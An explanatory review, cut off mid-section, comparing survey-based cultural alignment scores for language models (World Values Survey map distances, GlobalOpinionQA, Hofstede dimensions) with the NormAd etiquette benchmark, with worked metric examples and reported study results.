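# Situated cultural norm benchmarks and survey-based cultural alignment scores: do they agree?

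## Two ways to test a language model's fit with a culture

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write from huge amounts of existing text, most of it in English and much of it by Western web users. People all over the world now use them for writing and advice, and an answer that suits one group can seem out of place to another. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) mentions an Arabic model that linked prayer with drinking alcohol. Researchers have two main ways to go beyond such anecdotes and test how well a model fits a given culture.

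One way is to ask the model questions from surveys of people. The World Values Survey (WVS), a repeated survey of values and beliefs with national samples from about 120 countries and territories, includes the question "How important is God in your life?" Respondents pick a number from 1 (not at all important) to 10 (very important). A researcher asks a model the same question and compares its number with the answers of, say, the Indian sample. No number is correct in itself, since a 9 puts a model close to a devout population but far from a secular one. The result is a survey-based alignment score, which measures how close a model's answers are to those of a country's population. Researchers seldom rely on a single question. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, combined answers to ten such questions into a position on the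 Inglehart–Welzel map, a two-axis chart of national values, and measured the model's distance from each country.

The other way is to use a situated norm benchmark, in which a model has to judge, or supply knowledge for, a concrete everyday situation in a named culture. Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024) built *NormAd*, a collection of about 2,600 short stories on etiquette in 75 countries, for this purpose. In one story, Sarah goes to a friend's home for dinner and starts eating with her left hand when the food arrives. The model has to say whether what she did is socially acceptable, answering yes, no or neither. If the dinner takes place in India, the expected answer is no, because people there generally consider eating with the left hand disrespectful. Each answer is either right or wrong, and the model's score is the share it gets right.

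Researchers describe both kinds of result as evidence about "cultural alignment", but they are interchangeable only if a good score on one kind of test predicts a good score on the other. If it doesn't, a developer preparing a model for Indian users could run only the survey questions, get a good score, and wrongly conclude that the model will also handle a question about dinner manners.

### Values and practices

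Surveys are usually said to measure values (what people consider important), and situated benchmarks to measure practices (what people do). Agarwal and colleagues sort their tests this way, using a distinction from the psychologist Geert Hofstede.

Hofstede describes culture as an onion in BBVA OpenMind's *The concept of culture*. The outermost layer consists of symbols, such as words, dress and flags. Next come heroes, the real or imaginary people who serve as models for behaviour, and then rituals, activities that achieve nothing technically but that a group considers socially essential, such as ways of greeting and showing respect. Hofstede calls these three layers practices. Outsiders can see them, but their meaning lies in how insiders interpret them. The core consists of values, which he defines as strong feelings with a plus and a minus pole, such as good against evil or clean against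 dirty. He says children acquire most of their basic values before the age of ten, without noticing, whereas people keep learning and unlearning practices all their lives.

The God question tests the core of the onion and Sarah's dinner tests the ritual layer, but the tests match the layers only loosely. Strictly, Sarah's story is about a norm, which is different from a practice because plenty of people break norms they would defend. *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP*, a review by Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen of work on culture in natural language processing, defines norms and morals as rules or principles that govern behaviour and everyday reasoning. It defines values as beliefs or desirable ends, ranked by importance, that guide how people evaluate things. The survey questions are not purely about values either. Of the ten behind the cultural map, one is whether the respondent has ever signed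 a petition, which is about conduct, and another is how justifiable abortion is, which requires judging an act, much as NormAd does. So "values against practices" describes the main emphasis of each kind of test, but the two overlap.

Hofstede warns that survey answers "should not always be taken literally", because researchers can't observe values directly and have to infer them from behavior, which includes filling in a questionnaire. There is good reason to think that a person's answers reflect underlying values, but researchers still need to show that a language model's answers do.

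Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?*, distinguish methods in a similar way. They call a test top-down if it uses direct questions about values ("how important is it to do work that is interesting?") and bottom-up if the model has to work out which social norms a narrative involves.

### Default and country-prompted answers

In either kind of test, a researcher can ask the model a question without naming a culture, which gives a default answer. The researcher can also tell the model to answer for a particular country, or as someone from that country, which gives a country-prompted answer.

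Tao and colleagues tested models with and without a country in the prompt. Their default instruction begins "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question". The country-prompted version adds that this person was born and lives in a particular country, such as Thailand. The rest of the prompt, including the question and the answer scale, stays the same. Later studies have kept this distinction. For example, *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) compares "generic" prompts with country-conditioned ones.

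A model's default answer and its answer as a member of a given culture measure different things. Suppose a model rates the importance of God at 3 by default and at 9 when told to answer as an average Indian. The 3 reflects the model's assumptions when it has no information about the user, which is the usual case because most users don't start a conversation by stating their nationality. The 9 shows what the model has learned about India, or at least can imitate. A model can do badly on one measure and well on the other.

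Default answers are also not entirely neutral. A model told to answer as an "average human being" could take the instruction literally and report something like the world average, whatever its own leaning. Researchers therefore vary the wording. Tao and colleagues rotated through ten descriptions, including "a typical person" and "a world citizen". Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, kept that rotation and also changed the tone of the instruction from neutral to friendly or combative. Language and content can also hint at a culture. Agarwal and colleagues translated some questions into Hindi, which hints at India without naming it. Liu, Samir and colleagues used film plots from four countries, and they acknowledge that names and traditions in a plot can reveal its origin even when the prompt does not.

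All this complicates any comparison with NormAd. Its stories contain no place names, and in its three main conditions the model always receives some context alongside the story:

- the country alone ("India")
- the country together with a broad value, such as hygiene in dining
- a rule of thumb, meaning the explicit norm behind the story, such as "avoid eating with your left hand"

NormAd reports a baseline without context only in an appendix, while many survey scores rest on a model's default answers, given without any cultural context in the prompt. Comparing such a survey score with a NormAd score therefore means comparing a model's default answers with its answers when the prompt supplies context. If the two scores disagree, the reason may be the different prompts rather than the difference between values and norms.

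For a fair comparison, default survey answers should be compared with answers to the stories told without context, scored against each country's expected answers in turn. Country-prompted survey answers should be compared with answers to the stories that come with a country name. The surveys have no natural equivalent of the rule-of-thumb condition; an equivalent would be to tell a model that most Indians consider God very important and then ask how important an Indian considers God. Even in the best available pairing the tasks differ, because the model plays a person from the country in the survey but judges someone else's conduct by the country's standards in NormAd.

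### Four senses of agreement

Even if the prompts match, "the two tests agree" can mean at least four things, depending on what a researcher compares.

- Across models: the models that score well on the survey questions also score well on the stories.
- Across countries: the countries whose survey answers a model reproduces well are also the countries whose etiquette it judges well.
- Across questions on the same value: where a model matches a population's answers on religion, say, it also gets the stories that turn on religion right.
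- Through training: when developers train a model further to improve one score, the other score improves as well.

Agreement across models matters to someone choosing between models, agreement across countries matters to someone looking for populations that models serve badly, and the effect of training matters to a team deciding what training data to buy.

One kind of agreement does not guarantee the others, as the invented scores below show. In each cell, the number before the slash is a survey-based alignment score and the number after it is a score on situated stories. Both are out of 100, and higher is better.

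| | Country X | Country Y | Country Z | Average for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 / 50 | 50 / 60 | 40 / 70 | 50 / 60 |
| Model B | 70 / 60 | 60 / 70 | 50 / 80 | 60 / 70 |
| Model C | 80 / 70 | 70 / 80 | 60 / 90 | 70 / 80 |
| Average for the country | 70 / 60 | 60 / 70 | 50 / 80 | 60 / 70 |

The right-hand column shows each model's average across the three countries. Model C beats model B and model B beats model A, on both the survey and the stories, by the same margin each time. The correlation between the two tests' averages is +1, on a scale from −1 (exact opposition) to +1 (exact agreement). The bottom row shows each country's average across the three models. Country X comes first on the survey and last on the stories, country Z does the reverse, and the correlation is −1. Across all nine cells, ignoring model and country, the correlation is exactly 0.

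The pattern could have ordinary causes. Model C might simply be larger and better at following instructions, which would help it on any test. Country X's values might be close to the ones the models express by default, while few English texts describe its table manners, and the opposite might be true of country Z. A buyer could then choose a model well using the survey score alone. But a researcher who used the same score to find the country whose etiquette the models handle worst would pick country Z, where they handle it best. If models and countries swapped roles in the table, the two tests would agree perfectly across countries but rank the models in opposite orders.

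The table can't show whether the two tests agree across questions, because each cell averages over many questions. For example, model A's survey score of 60 in country X could come from 80 on religion and 40 on authority. Its story score of 50 could come from 70 on stories about religion and 30 on stories about authority, in which case the tests agree on where the model is strong. But the same score of 50 could also come from 30 on religion and 70 on authority, in which case they disagree.

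A table of finished models' scores also cannot establish what training does. Suppose model C outscores model A on both tests because it is larger. Training model A on the survey answers of country X might still raise only its survey score there, from 60 to 80, and leave its story score at 50.

Cross-cultural psychologists faced a version of this problem long before language models existed. National scores like Hofstede's are based on questions whose average answers correlate across countries. In his BBVA OpenMind essay, Hofstede points out that answers to the same questions usually do not correlate across individuals, and that the relationship may even reverse. Sociologists use the term "ecological fallacy" for applying a finding about societies to the people in them.

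### Reasons to expect agreement, and reasons to doubt it

We might expect the two tests to agree because values are supposed to shape norms. In Hofstede's model, people acquire the values at the core of their culture first, and these give the outer layers their meaning, so a test of values should tell us something about the rest. Tao and colleagues note that people's answers to value surveys such as the WVS correlate with real-world behaviour. Hofstede counted more than 400 significant correlations between his first five dimensions and data from other sources. For instance, people in countries that score high on individualism tend to walk faster and use the word "I" more often. NormAd also links values to norms, since each of its stories comes with a value from which the rule of thumb is meant to follow. And if texts about a country convey both its values and its manners, a model that has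 learned one may well have learned the other.

A value rarely determines a norm by itself. In a NormAd story set in Egypt, a guest named Michael empties his plate to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The expected answer is that this is unacceptable, because the rule there is to leave a little food as a sign of abundance and appreciation. Yet the value attached to the story is appreciation of the host's effort, which is what Michael wanted to express. A model could know perfectly how much Egyptians value hospitality and still misjudge his action.

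A deeper worry is that people's attitudes may not match their conduct. The best-known country-level example is GLOBE, a large international study of leadership and organisational behaviour that measured cultural values and cultural practices separately. On seven of nine dimensions, societies that scored higher on the practice tended to score lower on the corresponding value. These negative correlations were statistically significant, and the researchers had expected positive ones.

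Maseland and van Hoorn (2009), in *Explaining the negative correlation between values and practices*, offered an explanation from elementary economics. The more people have of something, the less they tend to want more of it. People in a very orderly society may express little desire for more order, although they would miss it badly if they lost it. On this account, value surveys generally measure marginal preferences, meaning what people would like more of given what they already have, and not their underlying values. Hofstede (2010), in *The GLOBE debate*, objected that GLOBE had used "values" and "practices" in a sense entirely different from his own, and he questioned what the study had really measured. If he is right, GLOBE does not show that values and practices oppose each other, but it is still a clear example of a negative correlation between two measures with closely related labels.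 Two tests that are both called measures of cultural alignment carry the same risk.

With language models, there is a further reason to doubt that survey answers predict behaviour. Liu, Samir and colleagues argue that value surveys assume people largely live in line with what they report, apart from a tendency to give respectable answers. A model has no consistent persona behind its answers, and its training rewards human-like responses one prompt at a time. Tao and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own method. Even if people's survey answers predict their behaviour, a model's may not predict how it behaves in everyday use. Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen make the same point about direct questioning of models in general.

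The gap between what people say and what they do applies only partly here, though. In Sarah's story, the model doesn't act but judges Sarah's conduct in one word. Comparing survey scores with NormAd scores therefore means comparing two kinds of stated answers, which should match more easily than people's words and actions do.

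## Survey scores: how they are computed and how stable they are

A survey-based alignment score turns many answers into a single number. The three main methods are placing the model on a map of national values, comparing its distribution of answers with a country's, and calculating its scores on Hofstede's dimensions. The same model can look Western by one method and not by another.

### Distance on the cultural map

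Tao and colleagues rebuilt the Inglehart–Welzel map from survey data before placing any model on it. They combined the WVS with the European Values Study, which includes the same questions. This gave them 393,536 responses from 112 countries and territories, collected between 2005 and 2022. The calculation has five steps.

1. Standardise the answers. For each of the ten questions, subtract the average human answer and divide by the standard deviation. A question with ten answer options then carries no more weight than one with four.
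2. Reduce ten numbers to two. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sums of answers that capture the most variation between respondents. One sum becomes the axis from survival to self-expression values, and the other the axis from traditional to secular-rational values.
3. Rescale both sums to match the published map. Multiply the survival/self-expression score by 1.81 and add 0.38; multiply the traditional/secular score by 1.61 and subtract 0.01.
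4. Average the respondents' positions within each country. Five countries drop out because they lack valid answers to at least one question, which leaves 107.
5. Put the model's ten answers through the same calculation, keeping the human averages and weights, and measure the straight-line distance from the model's point to the country's.

The distance between a model at (x₁, y₁) and a country at (x₂, y₂) is √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²). A smaller distance means better alignment. GPT-4o's default answers put it 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan.

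The two axes account for only 39% of the variation in people's answers, so two models can give quite different answers and still get the same point. A model's default answers also produce only one point, so they can't score well for both Jordan and Finland. NormAd doesn't have this limit, because a model could in principle judge the stories correctly for all 75 countries.

### Comparing the spread of answers

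The map represents a country by its average, which hides disagreement within the country. GlobalOpinionQA allows a comparison that preserves this disagreement. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built this set of questions and a measure of how similar a model's answers are to a given country's in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. The questions come from the WVS and the Pew Global Attitudes Survey (*Dataset Card for GlobalOpinionQA*).

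For each question, the researcher compares the share of people in the country who chose each option with the probability the model assigns to it. The similarity is one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance between these two distributions, and the country's score is the average similarity over all questions.

Suppose a question has four options, from 1 (strongly agree) to 4 (strongly disagree), and opinion in a country is polarised, with 40% choosing option 1, 10% option 2, 10% option 3 and 40% option 4. The model's distribution is concentrated in the middle, with 10%, 40%, 40% and 10% on the same options.

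- Average the two lists option by option. Here every option comes to 25%.
- Measure how far each list is from that average. For each option, multiply the share by the base-2 logarithm of the share divided by the average share, then add up the results. For the country, 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.25) is 0.271 and occurs twice, and 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.25) is −0.132 and also occurs twice. The total is 0.278. The model's total is the same, because it has the same percentages in a different order.
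- Take the average of the two totals (0.278) and then its square root (0.527). The similarity is 1 − 0.527, or about 0.47.

The average answer is 2.5 in both lists, so comparing averages would show a perfect match. Without the square root, the similarity would be 0.72, so scores calculated with and without it are not comparable.

WorldValuesBench, which Zhao and colleagues built from Wave 7 of the WVS, asks a model to predict a respondent's answer to a survey question from that person's demographic details. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* puts the number of such examples at more than 20 million. To do well, a model has to capture how values differ within a country, for instance between generations, as well as its overall views.

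The benchmark also uses a different score, the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. In the example above, 30% of the model's answers would have to move from 2 to 1 and another 30% from 3 to 4, a distance of 0.6 steps. The Jensen–Shannon distance ignores the order of the options, so it penalizes mistaking "strongly agree" for "agree" as much as mistaking it for "strongly disagree".

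### Hofstede's six dimensions

The Values Survey Module has 24 questions, four for each of Hofstede's dimensions, and every question has five answer options. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, put slightly reworded versions to eight models. They simulated 50 respondents for each model and prompt, following Hofstede's recommendation, and set the models' randomness to the maximum so that the answers would vary as people's do. They then averaged the answers to each question and put the averages into Hofstede's formulas. The one for individualism is:

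Individualism = 35 × (m04 − m01) + 35 × (m09 − m06) + C

Here m04 is the average rating for job security, m01 for having enough time for personal life, m09 for a job that family and friends respect, and m06 for interesting work. A rating of 1 means "of utmost importance" and 5 means "of very little or no importance". The score therefore rises when respondents care more about free time and interesting work than about security and their family's respect. The other five formulas have the same form, with multipliers between 25 and 40. To compare a model with a country, Luther and Brown added up the absolute gaps on all six dimensions, so a smaller total means better alignment.

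The large multipliers make these scores sensitive to small changes in the answers. If the average answer to one of the individualism questions shifts by one step, the score changes by 35 points on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 100. Across the seven prompts that Luther and Brown used, Llama 3.1's individualism score takes only two values, 6.95 and 41.95. Its scores when answering as an Indian and as an American differ by the equivalent of one step on one question.

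The constant C moves every score on a dimension up or down by the same amount, and Luther and Brown chose it to bring the midpoint to 50. In their results, the highest and lowest scores on each dimension add up to exactly 100, which implies that they took the midpoint from the models' own answers. If so, adding one model with extreme answers would change every other model's distance from every country.

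### Results with and without a named country

Telling a model which country to answer for usually moves it closer to that country on the cultural map. GPT-4o's average distance from the 107 countries fell from 2.42 to 1.57 when Tao and colleagues named the country. *Prompt Programming* repeated the procedure with five open-weight models, including Llama 4, Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Their average distances were between 2.2 and 3.2 by default and between 1.0 and 2.0 when the prompt named the country.

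These averages include some countries for which alignment got much worse. Naming the country reduced GPT-4o's distance from 4.10 to 0.36 for Jordan but increased it from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland. GPT-4o's default answers were already close to Finland's, and it overshot when prompted to answer as a Finn. Across the five models Tao and colleagues tested, naming the country improved alignment for 71% to 81% of countries.

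Researchers can also optimise the prompt for the score. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* used a program to search for instructions that shortened the distance on the map, then tested them on countries left out of the search. The best instructions cut Llama 4's average distance from 2.01 to 0.82, though Llama 3.3 did slightly better with the simple hand-written prompt.

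Luther and Brown's results with Hofstede's questionnaire are less encouraging. The table gives each model's total distance from China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States.

| Model | Closest country by default | Total distance, default | Total distance, country-prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Iran | 710 | 668 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | United States | 1,037 | 792 |
| Claude Opus 4 | United States | 1,011 | 896 |
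| Mistral Large | Japan | 1,234 | 931 |
| Llama 3.1 | Iran | 699 | 962 |
| GPT-4.1 | United States | 1,015 | 978 |
| GPT-5 | United States | 1,174 | 1,006 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | United States | 1,215 | 1,050 |

Each total is the sum of 36 gaps, so GPT-5 was still off by an average of 28 points per dimension when the prompt named the country. Naming the country reduced the total for seven of the eight models, but often not by much. GPT-5's distance from Japan went from 255 to 253 and its distance from Iran from 202 to 203. Its answers as an Iranian were closer to China's actual scores (84 points away) than its answers as a Chinese person were (181 points away). The model may be applying a general picture of a non-Western society, largely regardless of which one the prompt names. When told to answer as a French person, all eight models gave answers closer to the United States' scores than to France's.

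The two instruments also give different results for GPT-4. On Tao and colleagues' map, its default answers are closest to Australia, Iceland and New Zealand and farthest from Jordan, Moldova and Tunisia. On Hofstede's dimensions, Iran is the closest of the six countries and the United States the farthest. Differences in the prompts, the randomness settings and perhaps the version of GPT-4 could explain some of this. Even so, a situated benchmark that agreed with one of these survey scores could easily disagree with the other.

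### Changing the format of the question

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, set out to test three assumptions behind survey scores:

- alignment is a property of the model and not of the test's design
- alignment with a culture on some issues predicts alignment with it on others
- a prompt can reliably make a model answer like people from a given culture

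They used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large.

One study gave models 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions and varied only the presentation, either by reversing the order of the answer options or by having the model reply with an option's number instead of its text. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

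Situated tasks can also be sensitive to how the question is asked. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters to express opposite poles of Hofstede's dimensions, such as individualism and collectivism, and asked the five models to rate the results. Requiring a reason before the rating had a large effect on preferences between long-term and short-term orientation (0.77 on their measure) and almost no effect on preferences for power distance (0.015). Anyone who checks survey scores for this sensitivity before comparing them with situated scores should check the situated scores too.

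In the prompting test, the models had to answer the 180 questions as people from each of 15 countries. With a prompt from earlier research, the average distance between a model's answers and people's answers was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries' answers. An automatically optimised prompt reduced the ratio to 1.94. By this measure, a randomly chosen foreign country's answers would still be closer, on average, to a country's own answers than those of a model prompted to imitate it. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because GlobalOpinionQA holds results for whole populations, while a model has to pick one option each time. A typical individual's answers would also be some way from the national average.

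Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their designs in advance, so they can't pick the format that gives the most striking result, and that others try to overturn the findings by varying the method. They do not conclude that survey evaluations are fundamentally invalid.

### From one issue to another

The assumption about different issues is important. If a model's fit with a country on religion is a poor predictor of its fit on work, there is little reason to expect either to predict how well it knows that country's table manners.

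Khan and colleagues tested this indirectly. They divided 65 countries among the five models, had each model answer Hofstede's questionnaire for its share, and grouped similar countries using all six dimensions. Then they repeated the grouping with every possible subset of dimensions and checked how well the results matched the original groups. With only a few dimensions, the match was close to chance. With most of them, it rose above 0.8, where 1 means identical groups, though some increase is inevitable as the subset approaches the full set. Scores from real people showed much the same pattern. The experiment shows that a couple of Hofstede's dimensions are a poor guide to the rest, for humans and models alike. Because it compares only groupings of countries, it does not show whether a model that is accurate on one dimension is accurate on another.

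*Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It uses cultural consensus theory, an anthropological method that estimates a group's shared answer to each question and how strongly its members agree. Ten models, each with six prompts, answered WVS questions for ten countries. In the five countries that the researchers classed as multicultural, the models' shared answer matched the population's on every question about religion and 80% of those about corruption, but on 28% of those about economic values and 25% of those about migration. Some of the difference may come from the length of the answer scales, since an exact match is harder with ten options than with four. But the gaps are wide enough that a score based mainly on religious questions would be misleading about the other topics.

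### Right averages, wrong relations

Even where the models in that study found the right answer, they agreed with one another more than the population did, as on religion and corruption. This agreement is across models and prompts, so it does not show how much a single model's answers vary.

*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) examined how a single model's answers to different questions relate to one another. Suppose half a country wants religion to play a larger role in society, and half thinks mothers of young children should stay at home. If these are mostly the same people, the two answers correlate. A model that answered each question independently at random, with even odds, would reproduce both percentages but not the correlation.

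Libovický's self-correlation distance detects this kind of error. It uses the correlation between answers to every pair of questions, calculated across respondents for people and across repeated conversations for a model. The score is the distance between the two resulting tables of correlations. Libovický had four fairly small models (LLaMA 3, Mistral, EuroLLM and Qwen 2.5, with seven to nine billion parameters) answer 143 WVS questions in English, German and Czech, and compared them with people in six countries.

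Between pairs of countries in the human data, the self-correlation distance ranges from 0.64 to 0.95. Mistral came closest to the average American answers, with a mean squared difference of 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as large as the differences between Western countries. Yet its self-correlation distance from the American sample was 1.62, well above the human range, because its answers were too strongly correlated with one another, as if every respondent held a consistent ideology. LLaMA 3 had less accurate averages (0.059) but a smaller self-correlation distance (1.29). The two measures therefore rank these models in opposite order, although treating each conversation as a separate respondent is a debatable assumption.

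The best argument for surveys is that national samples show how much real populations differ, so a researcher can judge whether a model's error is large or small. A benchmark with one correct answer per question doesn't provide this scale.

How a model generates its answers also affected the result. Mistral's difference was 0.022 when it explained its reasoning first and Libovický sampled many conversations. When it still explained its reasoning but always chose the most probable next word, the difference rose to 0.188, more than twice the largest difference between any two of the six countries (0.069, between Germany and Iran).

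Two common metrics, mean squared difference and Kullback–Leibler divergence (which compares whole distributions), had a correlation of 0.47 over all models, languages and countries, or 0.72 when calculated on ranks. Libovický's abstract calls the correlation weak, though these values are closer to moderate. It varied by model, from 0.28 for LLaMA 3 to 0.83 for Mistral. Libovický recommends letting models reason before they answer, reporting several metrics and drawing at least 100 samples, whereas most earlier studies drew between one and ten.

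### The cultural map with varied prompts

Nguyen and Ahmad revisited the cultural map with twelve models, from small open ones to Claude Sonnet 4.6, using 30 versions of the system prompt in three tones. The main finding of earlier work held up. All ten models they could place on the map fell in its self-expression half, including the Chinese ones, and GPT-4o was close to where Tao and colleagues had placed it.

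The exact positions were much less dependable. Changing the tone alone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 units, while Qwen2.5-3B never moved more than 0.11. For comparison, GPT-4o's average distance from a country in Tao and colleagues' study was 2.42, and naming the country reduced it by only 0.85.

To see which answers were stable enough to interpret, Nguyen and Ahmad calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question. The noise is the spread of a model's answers over repeated runs plus their spread over the 30 prompts. The signal is the spread between the models' average answers. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42%), including six of the ten questions for GPT-4o. A high ratio means that the question can't reliably distinguish a model from the others, though the model's answer could still be precise enough to distinguish Jordan from Finland. This is a problem for anyone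 who wants to correlate models' survey scores with their scores on another test, because the correlation depends on differences between models.

Llama 3.1-8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 prompts, and AceGPT-7B, a model built for Arabic, refused the one on national pride. Neither has a position on the map, which requires answers to all ten questions. Rewording a question to avoid refusals can make its answers noisier. When the researchers asked about "the role of God" instead of how important God is, that question became the noisiest of the ten. Restoring the original wording lowered its median ratio from 1.45 to 0.95.

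Nguyen and Ahmad advise researchers to fix their prompts in advance, test at least one alternative, and report the uncertainty around every position. They also suggest leaving out questions with a ratio above 1 when drawing conclusions about a model's culture. In their data, this would remove a median of four questions per model. The questions removed would differ between models, so the models' remaining answers would no longer be directly comparable.

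## NormAd: judging whether everyday conduct is acceptable

A NormAd score is the share of stories a model judges correctly, so researchers don't have to choose between maps and distance measures, as they do with surveys. However, they must trust the answer key, and the prompt must give a model enough information to work out the expected answer. For about 30% of the stories, a prompt that gives only the country does not provide enough information.

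### From country profiles to stories

NormAd is a method, and NormAd-Eti ("Eti" for etiquette) is the set of 2,615 stories that Rao and colleagues made with it, though people often call both NormAd. The stories are based on the Cultural Atlas, an Australian website that describes customs country by country. According to the site's *About* page, the broadcaster SBS runs it with International Education Services and Multicultural NSW to help Australians get along with the migrants they meet. The *Our Process* page describes how researchers draft a profile, interview people from the community, revise the text and send it to community members and outside experts for review.

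Rao and colleagues gave GPT-4 the relevant part of a country's profile and had it write three things:

- a rule of thumb, meaning an action that is appropriate in that country but not in others, worded without any mention of place or religion
- a value, which is a more general version of the rule
- a story of up to five sentences, ending with the question of whether the character's action was socially acceptable

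The stories use first names and generic settings such as "a friend's house", and GPT-4 was instructed to leave out any hint that someone had made a faux pas. The character follows the rule in 943 stories, where the expected answer is "yes", and breaks it in 875, where the expected answer is "no". The other 797 stories are neutral, meaning they are unrelated to the rule attached to them, and the expected answer is "neither". The stories cover four topics: basic etiquette, eating, visiting and gifts.

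GPT-4 also helped check the results, as did 69 crowdworkers from the United States, Mexico and India. A majority of workers confirmed the label for 87% of the stories they checked, and 76% of the values followed from the Atlas. The workers didn't need to know anything about the country in question, because they were checking stories against the Atlas rather than checking whether the Atlas accurately described life in countries such as Egypt or Vietnam.

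### One story at three levels of context

In a story set in the United Kingdom, Alice confirms what time she is expected and then arrives ten minutes late. In each of NormAd's three conditions, a model judges whether her conduct is acceptable, and the expected answer is no.

- Country alone: the prompt names the United Kingdom. The model has to know that British hosts expect guests to be punctual.
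- Country and value: the prompt adds "respect for the host's time". The model still has to work out what that respect requires.
- Rule of thumb: the prompt gives the rule that guests should plan ahead and arrive within the agreed time, and doesn't name a country. The model only has to compare Alice's conduct with the rule.

*When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (Singh, Pathak and colleagues, 2026), an audit of the benchmark, includes two models' answers to this story. Mistral-7B, a small open model, objected to Alice's lateness when given the rule or the value, but accepted it when given only the country. The three levels are meant to reveal this pattern, in which a model can apply a norm but doesn't supply it. GPT-5.6 Luna, a much stronger model from OpenAI, accepted Alice's lateness every time, even when given the rule. It may have treated ten minutes as too short to count, which would reflect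 how strictly it applied the rule rather than a gap in its knowledge of Britain.

### The first results

Rao and colleagues tested models that are several generations old, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral-7B and versions of Llama 1 and 2. When given the rule of thumb, GPT-4 judged 87.6% of stories correctly and Mistral-7B 81.8%. The abstract gives the best models' accuracy as below 82%, perhaps because it excludes GPT-4 for having written the stories. The best models judged 59% to 63% correctly when given a country and a value, and 51% to 56% when given only the country.

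People did much better, reaching 95.6% when given the rule and 91.6% when given a country and a value. The second figure comes from only 36 stories, 12 each from China, India and South Korea, judged by three graduate students per country. Rao and colleagues didn't test people with the country alone, so nobody knows how far models fall short of humans in that condition.

Among topics, the early models did worst on gifts, where the norms can be very specific. In one story the rule is to give an odd number of flowers but never 13, and Anna brings her friend 11 roses. GPT-3.5 called this unacceptable even when the prompt included the rule. The models were also better at recognising acceptable conduct than violations, which Rao and colleagues attribute to a general tendency to agree. They were least accurate on neutral stories. Even with the rule, the best models got only 42% of these right, compared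 with 98% for people.

GPT-4's recall, averaged over the three labels, rose from 0.44 without any context to 0.49 when the prompt named the country. (Recall is the share of stories with a given label that the model gets right.) It reached 0.60 when the prompt also gave a value and 0.87 when it gave the rule. Mistral-7B also gained little from the country's name, going from 0.48 to 0.54. These averages include the neutral stories, which a country's name can't help a model recognise, so they may understate how much models used the name in the other stories.

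### Neutral stories without their rule

In one neutral story, Maria arrives early, greets her host warmly and thanks her before leaving. The attached rule is to dress neatly and avoid old or dirty clothes. A model given the rule can answer "neither", because the rule has no bearing on Maria's behaviour. When the prompt gives only the country, the question is whether her behaviour is acceptable in Peru. A person who knows Peru could answer yes or no, but the expected answer is still "neither" because of the clothing rule, which the prompt leaves out.

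Singh and colleagues measured how much this matters by running seven models on the benchmark. Five are open models with three to nine billion parameters. The other two, which they class as frontier models, are GPT-5.6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The table shows averages over all seven.

| Context in the prompt | Accuracy | Recall, yes stories | Recall, no stories | Recall, neutral stories |
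|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb | 0.784 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.470 |
| Country and value | 0.612 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.141 |
| Country alone | 0.546 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.048 |

Accuracy falls by about 24 percentage points when models are given only the country instead of the rule. Neutral stories make up 30% of the benchmark but account for just over half of that fall, about 13 points. Another 9 points come from violations that the models accepted once they no longer had the rule. Those 9 points are informative, because a model familiar with the country's manners could have avoided the mistakes.

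The neutral stories also limit country-level scores. A model that never answers "neither" can score at most 69.5%, even if it judges every yes and no story correctly. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 65.3% but got every neutral story wrong, so it judged about 94% of the other stories correctly. Most of its errors were on neutral stories, and its score therefore doesn't mean that it misjudges a third of everyday situations.

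The wording of the question contributes to the problem even when the prompt includes the rule. The original prompt doesn't explain the option "neither", so a model could take it to mean the case is ambiguous. Singh and colleagues added a sentence telling models to choose "neither" if the rule does not apply. Average recall on neutral stories rose from 0.47 to 0.80 when the prompt gave the rule of thumb, but only from 0.05 to 0.17 when it gave just the country. The models also began to choose "neither" where they shouldn't, and their accuracy on yes and no stories with the rule fell by 13 points.

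A vaguer sentence, which merely allowed "neither" for cases that were not clearly yes or no, raised recall with the rule to 0.66. Some of the apparent overconfidence in the original results may therefore have come from unclear instructions about when to use the third option.

### Applicability and conformity

Singh and colleagues argue that a model answering a NormAd question decides both whether the norm applies to the action (applicability) and, if it does, whether the action follows the norm (conformity). They tested the two separately. For applicability, a model had to say whether the rule, or the country's norms, had any bearing on the action, regardless of whether the action was acceptable. For conformity, it had to answer yes or no to the original question, but only for the 1,818 stories with an applicable rule.

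They scored both tests with Youden's J, a measure from medical diagnostics:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

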